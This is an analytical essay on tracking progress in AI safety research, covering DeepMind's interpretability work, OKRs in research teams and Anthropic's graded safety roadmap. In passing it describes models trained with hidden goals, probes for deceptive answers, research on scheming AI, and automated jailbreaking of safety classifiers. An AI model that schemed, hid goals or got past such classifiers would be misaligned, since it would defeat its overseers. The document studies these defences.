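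Measures of interpretability can fail in the same way. Researchers often ask a language model to explain each latent, then average the scores for how well the explanations predict its activity. Smith and colleagues describe how an SAE could score well even if its most important latents were unreadable. Suppose 96,000 of its 100,000 latents each detected one specific pair of words, while the other 4,000 did all the useful reconstruction of the model's activations in an unreadable way. 96% of the latents would still look clear. Weighting each latent's score by how often it is active reveals the problem.

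In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh worries about a slower effect. Methods that study a model's internals take extra effort, and proxy tasks compare them with methods that don't. The work that continues is whatever does best on those tasks, which may not be the work that produced any understanding.

The DeepMind team argues that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. SAEs were useful there, as they often are when nobody knows what to look for. But the task had a loophole, because the researchers had access to the model's training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Some of the winning methods amounted to an elaborate search for those documents.

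### What the team has achieved since

The best evidence so far on whether the change was worthwhile comes from *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which covers all of DeepMind's work on the safety of advanced AI. The clearest success is the linear probe, which was only the baseline in the harmful-requests test and whose strong performance surprised the team. The interpretability researchers have since worked on probes for Google's Gemini models and helped deploy them to protect against misuse.

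The team has also built agents that compare the behaviour of two versions of a model, and several alignment projects at DeepMind have used them. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes extremely simple agents that find differences reliably, which is an example of trying simple methods first. The work on shutdown has grown into a research area that Shah and Farquhar call model forensics, which investigates whether suspicious behaviour has a malign cause. The team has not abandoned SAEs, and has released a new set for outside researchers to use.

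This is better evidence of usefulness than reconstruction error was, because other people chose to rely on the results. But it is DeepMind's own account, and it gives no figures for how many projects the team dropped after two weeks or how long the successful ones took, so it can't show that proxy tasks made the team faster. Models also became much more interesting to study over the same period, which would have helped under any strategy. A probe that catches harmful users is only indirect evidence about catching deceptive models, and Shah and Farquhar still think it is very hard to build tests that would hold up against a deceptive model.

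### What informal public updates add

DeepMind's team copied the format of its updates from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) collect developing ideas and minor points that will probably never become a paper, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. DeepMind's team made the same request in its first update and tried to state how confident it was in each result. The posts are quick to produce, and the second was published with two "TODO" notes still in the text.

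These updates let the team publish negative results that are too small for a paper. The first included failed attempts to test SAEs on artificial models with known inner workings, and reading about them could have saved another group some weeks. Researchers who publish only papers tend to omit or barely mention such findings. In a comment on the second update, one researcher recalled a 2023 project that had already found that linear probes worked very well for classification. The result appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the researcher now thinks it deserved more attention. The second update won praise, and the forum's editors promoted it partly because it reported negative results and a change of direction.

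The team has continued the practice in 2026 with a numbered series of short posts. The third, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, reports that, contrary to the team's expectations, most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from its initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), and not from later stages. The obvious next step is to remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data, but the fourth post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly and discusses seven possible reasons. A journal might have wanted an explanation first, but other companies that filter their data can use the warning now.

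Public updates are less useful for spotting a stall as it happens. Eleven months passed between the first two, and readers of the first mostly saw a productive team. Public updates do leave a dated record of what a team was aiming for, which makes it harder to change that account later. They would give earlier warning if each one repeated the project's main question and the team's current answer. In April 2024, the team might have written: "Are SAEs useful for the problems we care about? We don't know, and most of our current experiments won't help us find out."

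## Objectives and key results in research organisations

Objectives and key results (OKRs) pair each objective with a few measurable results that would show the team had achieved it. This should make it harder for a team to meet its goals without learning whether its work is useful. In early 2024, for example, DeepMind's interpretability team could have met both of its goals for sparse autoencoders without learning whether the technique was useful. Many technology companies use OKRs, but hardly anyone has studied their use in research organisations.

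### From Intel to Google

Andrew Grove developed objectives and key results at Intel, where managers already used an older method called management by objectives. *Objectives and Key Results in Software Teams* (Butler, Zimmermann and Bird, 2023) reports that under the older method, executives often set goals without involving the people who did the work, nobody updated the goals, and some became mere numbers that motivated no one. In Grove's version, an objective nearly always had key results, the whole company could see everyone's goals, and the goals were reviewed every quarter.

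Grove summed up the system in two questions, which Google's *Set goals with OKRs* repeats: where do I want to go, and how will I pace myself to see if I am getting there? John Doerr joined Intel in 1975 and named the system OKRs. He later invested in Google and introduced OKRs to its leaders in early 2000.

Google now sets OKRs every year and every quarter, usually three to five objectives with about three key results each. At the end of the quarter, the team scores each key result from 0 to 1. For example, a key result of launching six features scores 0.5 if the team launches three. The objective's score is a rough average of its key results' scores. Many teams also check their progress halfway through the quarter, and Butler and colleagues describe a monthly review.

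### Commitments and stretch goals

Google's internal guidance, reprinted in What Matters' *Google's OKR Playbook*, separates committed OKRs from aspirational ones. Google expects teams to score 1.0 on committed OKRs, and to change staffing and schedules if necessary to do so. A team that can't credibly promise a 1.0 has to tell management promptly, and a miss leads to a review of what went wrong. An aspirational OKR, or stretch goal, describes something the team wants to achieve but doesn't yet know how to. Google expects these to average about 0.7, with a lot of variation, and thinks a team that always scores 1.0 on them should aim higher.

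A missed stretch goal is therefore weak evidence that a project has stalled. O'Reilly's *An Extremely Short History of OKRs* recommends key results that the team has a 50% chance of reaching. If a sound project has three of these each quarter, all independent and either met or missed, it has a one in eight chance of missing all three. If one project in ten is stalled, and a stalled project has a 10% chance of meeting each key result, then a score of zero raises the chance of a stall from 10% to 39%. Three missed weekly goals gave 44% on similar assumptions, and took three weeks instead of thirteen. Even a score of 0.33, with one key result met, lowers the chance of a stall to 7%.

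Commitments are much more informative about whether a project has stalled if sound projects nearly always keep them. If sound projects keep 95% of their commitments, a single miss raises the probability of a stall from 10% to 67%. If they keep 53%, as Brauer's group did with its weekly goals, the same miss raises it to only 18%.

Research teams can often promise to run a test by a certain date, but rarely that it will produce a particular result. It makes sense for them to commit to tests and treat the results they hope for as stretch goals.

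Google's published advice is inconsistent about when to drop a stretch goal. *Set goals with OKRs* suggests that teams use reviews during the quarter to abandon objectives they clearly won't achieve. The guidance from What Matters calls it a mistake to drop a stretch goal for lack of progress, because that hides lasting problems such as a poor understanding of the task. The second rule seems safer for research. A team that has ruled out an idea can close the objective and record why, but a team that has simply made no progress should keep the objective on its list, so that a manager can see if it carries over into a third quarter.

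### Two sets of OKRs for the probe team

The invented probe team works for twelve weeks, or about a quarter. Suppose its probe again scores 0.99 on the team's own data and 0.61 on another group's. The team can then spend the second half of the quarter either labelling more answers or investigating why the probe fails on unfamiliar data.

The first set of OKRs counts outputs. Its objective is "Build a detector for deceptive answers."

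| Key result | Score if the team keeps labelling | Score if the team runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Label 8,000 answers by week ten | 1.0 (the team labelled over 8,000) | 0.25 (it labelled 2,000) |
| Train a probe that scores at least 0.95 on held-back answers by week six | 1.0 (it scored 0.99) | 1.0 (it scored 0.99) |
| Release the dataset with a guide to borderline cases by week twelve | 1.0 | 0.0 |
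| Average | 1.0 | 0.42 |

The second set measures progress by the number of questions answered. Its objective is "Find out whether a probe can detect kinds of deception that were not in its training data."

| Key result | Score if the team keeps labelling | Score if the team runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the probe's score on another group's dataset by week six | 1.0 (it scored 0.61) | 1.0 (it scored 0.61) |
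| If the score is below 0.80, test two possible reasons by week nine | 0.0 | 1.0 (neither more answers nor new wording helped) |
| Compare the probe with a language model prompted to flag deception by week eleven | 0.0 | 1.0 (the prompted model scored 0.85) |
| Average | 0.33 | 1.0 |

The probe fails in both quarters. With the output version of the key results, a manager sees a full score for the quarter in which the team learned less, and might conclude that the targets were too easy and ask for 20,000 answers next time. After the quarter of testing, the manager sees 0.42 and may think the team had a bad quarter.

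With the question version, the manager would see the two zeros and ask what happened after week six. The 1.0 in the other column doesn't mean the probe works, so the manager has to read the answers as well as the score. The answers suggest the team should stop work on this probe and look more closely at the prompted model.

Google's test for key results is whether a team could score 1.0 on all of them and still miss the point of the objective. This test would have revealed the problem with the output version at the start, because none of its three key results mentions unfamiliar deception.

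The question version fits Google's rules better than it may appear to. Google tells teams to avoid words like "analyze" in key results because they describe activities. In one example, it replaces "assess Colossus latency" with publishing measurements of latency (how long the system takes to respond) from six clusters by 7 March. The team would meet that goal whether latency was high or low.

Google warns that a team probably has no real plan if all its key results are due on the last day of the quarter. With a review every four weeks, the team would see at week eight that the tests due in week nine hadn't begun, in time to save 16 of the 24 person-weeks of labelling.

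A team can still game a key result phrased as a question by running a careless test and calling the question settled. The manager needs to know enough about the work to notice this, but doesn't need that knowledge to count labelled answers.

The team might also set a stretch goal of 0.80 on the other group's data. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5, so the team's result of 0.61 covers 0.11 of the 0.30 it needed, which gives a score of 0.37. A manager who scored it the way Google scores features would instead divide 0.61 by 0.80 and enter 0.76, which is slightly better than Google expects. Butler and colleagues recommend wording key results as a change "from x to y", which would prevent this mistake as long as the team uses 0.5 as x.

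### What the evidence on OKRs covers

Butler, Zimmermann and Bird of Microsoft carried out one of the larger studies. They interviewed 47 people in and around a software organisation of about 4,000 staff that had used OKRs to some extent for about two years. They then surveyed the whole organisation and received 512 replies (about 13%).

The survey asked people how effective their team was at six activities, such as defining, measuring and adjusting goals. A team got one point for each activity that the person rated "very" or "extremely" effective, which gave an "OKR maturity" score from 0 to 6. People whose teams scored higher also tended to report that they had a unified mission, worked on a team that valued creativity and were happy at the company. Teams that made decisions by experiment and worked in rapid iterations also scored higher.

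These are correlations between answers on a single questionnaire. People who like their jobs may rate everything more generously, and a team with a clear mission probably finds goals easier to write. The score also measures how well people think they handle goals, not what their teams achieved. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports from one company. Microsoft was also selling OKR software at the time, though the study does little to promote it.

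People who agreed that creating their software was challenging tended to give lower maturity scores. Goals may be harder to set when the work is hard, which would be a problem for research, or people who are struggling may simply give lower ratings.

The survey is more convincing about the difficulties of using OKRs. The most common difficulty was setting them, and only 45% of teams considered themselves effective at measuring goals. More than half of managers said they were not very effective at turning their superiors' OKRs into goals for their own teams. Managers and staff also disagreed about how often they discussed goals, with 65% of managers saying they communicated them at least weekly and 60% of non-managers saying they heard about them monthly.

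Reviews of the wider literature add little stronger evidence. Silva and Santos (2024), in *Surveying the Academic Literature on the Use of OKR*, found 47 academic studies, few of which examined OKRs in depth. Only 19 explained why an organisation had chosen the framework, and 11 of those cited its popularity as a reason, often its popularity with famous companies such as Google. The review mainly covered computing and information systems, so it could have missed a trial in a psychology journal.

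One study surveyed 204 staff at 26 Thai organisations that had adopted OKRs. Executives and operational staff agreed that OKRs brought their performance measures closer to the organisation's strategy, but some people saw no difference in whether employees accepted the measures used to judge them. A newer paper, *Objectives and Key Results in Large-Scale Agile Organizations* (Barbala, Moe and colleagues, 2025), studied a financial technology company and found that employees struggled to set goals and to fit OKRs to their tasks. Training and concrete routines such as "Monday Commitments" helped.

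There seems to be no controlled study of OKRs in research teams. Google supports its advice partly with research showing that specific, challenging goals can improve performance, but that research is about goals in general and can't show that scoring them every quarter helps a laboratory. Google also reports that sales and individual performance improved at the retailer Sears after it introduced OKRs to 20,000 employees, but gives no figures for the improvements.

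### A pilot at the Wellcome Sanger Institute

The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics research centre, tried OKRs in 2021 because its planning was inconsistent. Some teams used very long lists, and others used complicated charts with no clear link to the institute's strategy. Five operational teams, which support the scientists, volunteered for a three-month pilot. The institute's *OKRs* (2021) describes the pilot but was written before there were any results.

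Each team held a workshop to agree on its goals, and the final list was often very different from the manager's first draft. The software team had long said it should answer support requests faster, and setting OKRs finally led it to commit to doing so. Teams also showed their goals to other groups they would affect. The goals sometimes surprised those groups, and the two sides had to discuss whose priorities came first.

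Even these teams found key results hard to write. One difficulty was measuring whether a stock management policy was working, which is probably easier than measuring whether a biologist understands a disease better than a quarter earlier.

Allen Swann, who wrote the account, wasn't sure that OKRs would work for scientists. Swann thought rigid objectives were unlikely to help people who need to change direction as they make discoveries, but that ambitious targets might still be useful if scientists could adapt or abandon them. No scientific team took part in the pilot, so it didn't test this. The pilot does suggest that a research institute can benefit from the conversations OKRs force people to have, even before it has scored anything.

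### What AI safety organisations publish

No AI safety research team seems to have published a scored set of OKRs, though some may keep them internally. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mentions OKRs in a job advert for a *Security Strategy & Enablement Lead*, but as at the Sanger Institute, they are for a support team, in this case security. Anthropic has published dated safety goals, which are closer to committed OKRs than most public plans in the field.

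Other groups publish aims without scores. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) states that the core goal of its new risk assessment programme is to produce regular, comprehensive assessments of the frontier AI industry. An output goal is reasonable here because METR evaluates AI systems and the programme exists to produce assessments. A manager could count the assessments, but someone would still have to judge their quality.

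Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) presents the organisation's research aims as questions, such as whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. Nobody could settle either question in a quarter. To use them as objectives, the team would need to break them into smaller questions, each with a test and a date. Apollo also builds Watcher, a tool for monitoring coding agents, and ordinary OKRs would probably suit that product better than the research.

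Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI alignment, has published the closest example to the probe team's question version. It organised its first progress update, four months after its launch in October 2023, around its main uncertainties. One was whether the theory was useful in deep learning at all, since nobody knew if the theory's central quantities could be estimated at a large enough scale or if its predictions held for realistic models. In its report on 2024, Timaeus said it had confirmed key predictions and scaled its techniques to models with billions of parameters, which removed its main concerns about feasibility.

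Readers can compare the two reports to see what changed, which most updates don't allow. But Timaeus was judging its own progress, and a technique that runs on large models may still turn out less useful than its developers hoped, as DeepMind's sparse autoencoders did. A separate test of usefulness would have helped in both cases.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which works on community building rather than safety research, has made more use of numbers. In *CEA's plans for 2021*, it hoped that committed members would keep learning, chose time spent with its content as the key measure, and aimed to double the hours they spent viewing its online forum. But members could double their hours by following a long argument that taught them nothing. The centre could at least have asked some of them what they had learned.

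### When OKRs help a research organisation

OKRs are most useful when one team's work depends on another's. Google puts a shared project on the list of every team that has to contribute to it and writes out each team's part. Suppose another group maintained the storage software that crashed for the probe team in week three. If "activations saved reliably by week three" had been on that group's list, it would have had a reason to fix the crash before starting something else. Kuhn's engineers at the computing supplier might also have discovered sooner that their benchmark was out of date.

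Objectives and key results (OKRs) only work if people can see them. In Butler and colleagues' survey, 59% of respondents said they wanted or needed to see other teams' OKRs, but 76% didn't know how to find them. The organisation tracked them in 12 different tools.

The other benefit of OKRs is a short list of priorities. A laboratory with fifteen priorities can justify almost any experiment, so cutting the list to three forces it to turn some down. A software engineer writing in One Big Fluke (2014) thinks the real purpose of OKRs is to let people decide for themselves what to do next and which tasks matter more, but finds that they lead to micromanagement in small teams, especially when each person has their own set. Four people who talk every day, like the probe team, probably don't need OKRs for coordination.

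The first objection to using OKRs in research is that the length of a quarter is unrelated to how long a question takes to answer. The probe team could test the wording of its instructions in a day, while Timaeus needed about a year to answer its first doubts. Hiyacar, a company that dropped OKRs, asked why there was a deadline if important unfinished results rolled over to the next quarter. Deadlines also change how people work. Elegant Hack's *Are You Sure You Want to Use OKRs?* warns that teams with too many complicated OKRs scramble in the last month of the quarter and make a little progress on half of them.

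A research team can avoid most of this by setting a separate deadline for each question and replacing the question as soon as it is answered. DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration does this without a quarterly cycle. An organisation can still meet every three months to decide where people should work next.

Key results can favour whatever is easy to count, and this is hard to prevent. One person in Butler and colleagues' survey worried that a target for code contributions would push people to make many tiny commits. The software company PostHog required OKRs in 2022 but later backed away from them, as it explains in *You're doing quarterly planning wrong*. Its engineers agonised over choosing metrics, then felt that the metrics didn't match their own sense of progress. Its teams now write down possible goals, the reasons for them and what they would ship, and discuss those instead.

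In *The Problem with OKRs Isn't OKRs*, Danjou reports a similar split at the software company Mergify. OKRs worked fairly well for marketing, which had clear numbers such as sales leads, but engineers saw little value in spending hours on quarterly goals that wouldn't guide their daily work. The company eventually stopped using OKRs, which Danjou partly blames on its inexperience in product management. Companies that abandon a method may also be keener to write about it than those that keep it, so these accounts don't show how often OKRs fail.

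A partial remedy is to pair measures that trade off against each other, as O'Reilly recommends for quality and speed. The probe team could pair the share of lies caught with the share of honest answers wrongly flagged, since it is easy to improve either one by making the other worse. Pairing doesn't help with a goal such as understanding why the probe fails, which has no obvious numerical measure. For that goal, the team could commit to writing its best explanation by week nine, along with a prediction that would disprove the explanation if it failed, and ask someone outside the team to check the result.

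## Anthropic's public safety goals and how it graded them

In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, along with a log of what happened to each goal. Outsiders can rarely follow a large AI company's safety plans this closely. By October, Anthropic had declared six goals complete and retired a seventh, its only goal for alignment, which here means making sure that its models don't cause harm of their own accord.

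### Public goals instead of binding commitments

The Roadmap is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Earlier versions of the policy implied that the company would stop developing or releasing stronger models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise and introduced the Roadmap. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its progress openly.

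Anthropic says publishing its safety goals should push its departments to cooperate, since many of the goals need work from several departments with different managers. It also wants other AI developers to borrow the goals and publish their own, and wants policymakers and customers to see where safety practices are heading. Anthropic may change a goal, but says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because the company can't carry it out. The public version leaves out some details that could help attackers or reveal intellectual property. All full-time staff can read the full text, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company.

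Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) why he wanted flexible goals. Under the old policy, Anthropic worked out what would keep risks low and then committed to doing it. This went fairly well for making it hard to trick the models into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because many busy departments did work they might otherwise have neglected. But the next level of the policy implied protecting models from theft by governments. Karnofsky thinks the company could have managed this in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or taking a similarly drastic step. The work lost its urgency, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models weren't yet capable enough to trigger the requirement.

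Karnofsky compares a good goal to trying for a personal record in a 5K race, which improves a runner's time more than trying for the world record would. For each Roadmap goal, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible, and imagined circumstances in which it would regret the promise. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to be enough incentive to meet the goals, though he calls this an open question.

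Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that neither the goals nor the policy's "commitments" are really commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI wrote that they disliked the new policy at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably, partly because the Roadmap has concrete near-term goals and because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They also suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending on the goals. Two months later, Anthropic moved resources away from one of the goals.

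### What happened to each goal

Anthropic keeps the original wording of finished and changed goals in an archive, *Previous goals*, so readers can compare what it planned with what it reported.

| Original goal | Target date | Outcome | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April | It had chosen and begun two projects |
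| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March, with no successor goal | Other internal processes would drive the work |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July | Its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Finish the first phase of a mock secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without a focus on physical security | Resources went to wider security improvements and other work |
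| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full, and renamed | The old name suggested too narrow an approach |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 | It matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution through checks on training and behaviour | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, with some parts short of plan | The company wants to reconsider which alignment goals are effective |

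The mock research environment was meant to show how Anthropic could work under extreme security and how much this would slow people down. The first phase required only a list of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two.

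By October, Anthropic had produced the list, built prototypes and begun testing how much they would reduce productivity. It now plans to run models in isolated environments in the near future. This sounds more optimistic than the May entry, although running a finished model in isolation is probably easier than doing research that way. If the prototypes changed the company's mind, it learned something from them that it might not have learned from the original list.

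The other security project addresses the risk that an attacker secretly alters a model after training. Its prototype checks that outputs come from a particular set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic now signs all its internal model traffic, which has exposed one harmless fault. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research post on provable inference, so outsiders have some evidence besides the company's grade.

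The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests, and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks that get past them. Its goal was to have an internal method at least as good as all of these outsiders combined. In Anthropic's test, an automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions the outsiders had used, which made 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had taken weeks or months.

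This is good evidence, but it covers slightly less than the original goal. The goal included chemical weapons, but the reported test used only the classifiers for biological weapons. Comparing the system with the best human submission also leaves out the other jailbreaks that people found. Anthropic plans to publish a longer account, which could settle both points.

The data-retention goal shows that completing a goal can leave readers knowing less about what comes next. Anthropic has agreed to keep no data from some customers, which makes misuse harder to detect. The company finished its internal report on the issue three days early, then started a major project to change its practices for certain future models. It decided not to set a public date for that project because "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure. Those processes may well be enough, but outsiders can't see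 them, and the Roadmap exists partly because Anthropic believes public goals help with this kind of work.

### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic's alignment goal had three main parts. The company would keep the constitution up to date, check a representative sample of training data for serious conflicts with it, and systematically assess how its models behave. The assessments would use interpretability, and Anthropic would test its methods thoroughly, probably on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

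Anthropic reported in October that it had kept its Constitution current and that all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included interpretability evidence. It had tested its arguments on misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". The company had originally expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessments that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in those that did. The limited testing seems to fall in the high-confidence part. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would keep the Constitution current and check the training data.

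The interpretability result is also harder to judge than it looks. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to provide meaningful information beyond what behavioural tests show. The log entry establishes that the system cards included interpretability evidence, but not that this evidence added anything to what the behavioural tests had shown.

Anthropic stopped running the training-data check routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A more recent run also flagged nothing. Stopping could be sensible because it frees staff time. But when a check finds nothing, the data may be clean or the check may be weak. Anthropic could find out which by planting a few conflicting examples and seeing whether the check catches them. It doesn't mention such a test in its log entry.

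The company had already changed another part of the goal in July. It first planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", then specified within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new version. Anthropic called this a clarification, and the original phrase was vague. But if Anthropic deployed the model four months after an internal update, the public could now wait seven months for the new text instead of three.

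Anthropic says it retired the goal so that it could spend more time "reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment". It says it will publish more about its thinking but gave no date. It will continue to update the Constitution within the 90-day limit.

The log of 19 October leaves five dated goals:

- publish a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, by 15 December 2026
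- automate investigations of attacks that misuse its models, by 1 January 2027
- keep central records of its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, also by 1 January
- publish a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to, by 15 January 2027
- complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, by 1 July 2027.

None of these is an alignment goal, though the central records should help catch models that misbehave inside the company. In the Roadmap, Anthropic still expects to carry out alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate the work of top research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. That leaves little time, and Anthropic has no dated goal for improving the audits.

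As with key results for research, Anthropic could commit to running a test without committing to a particular result. For example, it could train ten models to have different hidden goals and commit to publishing by April how many of those goals its auditors identify without seeing the training data. Three out of ten would be disappointing, but Anthropic would still meet its commitment, and everyone would know how far to trust the audits.

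### Completing the work and reducing the risk

Most of the completed goals were outputs, such as an internal report, a policy document and two prototypes. Starting the security projects was closer to an activity. Goals like these are easier to plan and grade, and they are reasonable when the company needs to build something. But someone who reads only the completed goals can't tell how much safer the models have become.

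Even the red-teaming result is an intermediate step, because an automated attacker that finds more jailbreaks reduces risk only if Anthropic uses those jailbreaks to fix the classifiers. A useful next goal would be to build classifiers that withstand the same attacker longer than the old ones did.

Testing classifiers also can't reveal where they haven't been switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic overlooked its human feedback platforms, which contractors use. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that this raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also said the discovery made it think other undetected problems of this kind were more likely. A goal that measured the share of all model traffic covered by the filters might have exposed the gap, but only if the total included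 contractor traffic.

### Who checks the grades

Anthropic chooses the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund call this "grading its own homework". The company's reports do include unflattering details, such as the limited testing on misaligned models. After finding the missing filters, Anthropic also said that its February rating of the risk from its models should have been low rather than very low, The Next Web reports. Anthropic was candid in correcting the rating, but the original was wrong because the company hadn't thought to look at those platforms.

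The policy provides some checks on the Roadmap. Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company failed to meet. A Risk Report must get a full outside review if it covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Anthropic must also arrange an outside review, which may be private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Roughly once a year, a separate outside review examines whether the company followed its main procedures. This review doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewers might confirm that Anthropic updated its log without assessing whether the grades in it were fair.

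METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review of the August 2026 report, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low. But METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew on less information, relying only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. Both reviews covered sections on risk, not the Roadmap's grades.

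Some of the grades would be easy to check. Anthropic could give an outside expert the human and automated jailbreaks from its 24 comparisons without saying which were which. The expert could then judge which attack in each pair had extracted the more dangerous help. This would require strict security but not access to the rest of the company.

### A change of priority or a missed target

The postponed security phase is the best test of Anthropic's promise not to weaken goals merely because it can't carry them out. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the delay before the deadline and named the work it considered more valuable, the general list of security improvements. It also kept the postponed project and eventually did more than the first phase required. Karnofsky would presumably say the flexibility worked as intended.

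Readers still can't tell whether the switch worked. In May the company expected to make "significant progress" on the security list over the next few months. The October log adds two areas to the list, the physical security of data centres and the security of Anthropic's platforms, but doesn't show how much of the original list is complete. If Anthropic had reported finishing, say, 10 of 40 improvements by May and 25 by October, readers could see that the resources had gone where it said they would. A count like this probably wouldn't help an attacker much.

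The same ambiguity arose with a stricter rule, Anthropic's three-month deadline for safety evaluations. In 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That reason is believable, but a company that wanted an easier deadline could give the same one.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wants companies to honour the risk thresholds they set for themselves even when a particular case seems not to count, because people rushing to release a model will find excuses. He was writing about thresholds, but people can find excuses for moving dates too. Chief executive Dario Amodei has defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

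Anthropic could keep the flexibility and still grade each goal against its first deadline. By that standard, it finished the data-retention report, the output-checking prototype and the red-teaming system on time. It recorded two more goals as complete one day and seven days after their target dates, but didn't say when it finished them. It chose to delay the first phase of the secure environment, which was four and a half months late, and it only partly met the alignment goal. This is a respectable record for ambitious work, though less tidy than a tally of six completions and one retirement.

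Anthropic's forecasts would also be easier to check as percentages, because people can disagree afterward about what "high" or "moderate" confidence meant. If Anthropic set thirty goals over several years and gave each a 70% chance, it should meet about twenty-one. It has graded only seven goals, so it would be too early to judge its forecasts even if they were percentages.

### The policy deadlines and other laboratories

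As of 24 November, Anthropic had added nothing to the log since 19 October. The proposal on independent evaluators was not complete, but it is not due until 15 December. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation that address some of the same topics, including evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic might count the essay towards its policy goals. Readers can check any such decision against the original wording, which requires the proposal to cover how governments can support evaluators' access, how evaluators are funded and how to protect their independence.

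Around the same time, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay is some evidence that Anthropic will give up time for safety when no binding rule requires it. But "satisfied" is a much looser test than beating human jailbreakers on 24 comparisons, and outsiders would find it hard to dispute the company's judgement that it had met that test.

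No other large AI laboratory seems to publish a comparable set of dated safety goals with grades. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's scaling policy, and hoped they would adopt Roadmaps too. In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

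Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good Roadmap. He expects outsiders to compare companies' Roadmaps and put pressure on the companies with weaker ones. They can't do this until a second company publishes a Roadmap.

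## Progress reports to funders and boards

Anthropic can move its self-imposed deadlines, but a small research team that misses a deadline often has to explain the delay to a funder who can stop paying. Funders differ greatly in how closely they follow the work. The best data on close tracking by funders come from energy research.

### Quarterly reviews at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a US government agency that funds risky energy technology. It took many of its methods from DARPA, the military research agency. According to Executive Gov, a news site about federal agencies, ARPA-E has funded more than 1,000 projects since 2009 and reviews their milestones every quarter.

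*An Assessment of ARPA-E* (National Academies, 2017) covers the agency's first six years and uses internal project data that Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney had analysed. The average award was $2.3 million. Before the work starts, each team agrees on milestones with a programme director, a technical expert at the agency. Every quarter the team sends a report and meets the director, who can change the milestones, the budget or the length of the project, or recommend ending it.

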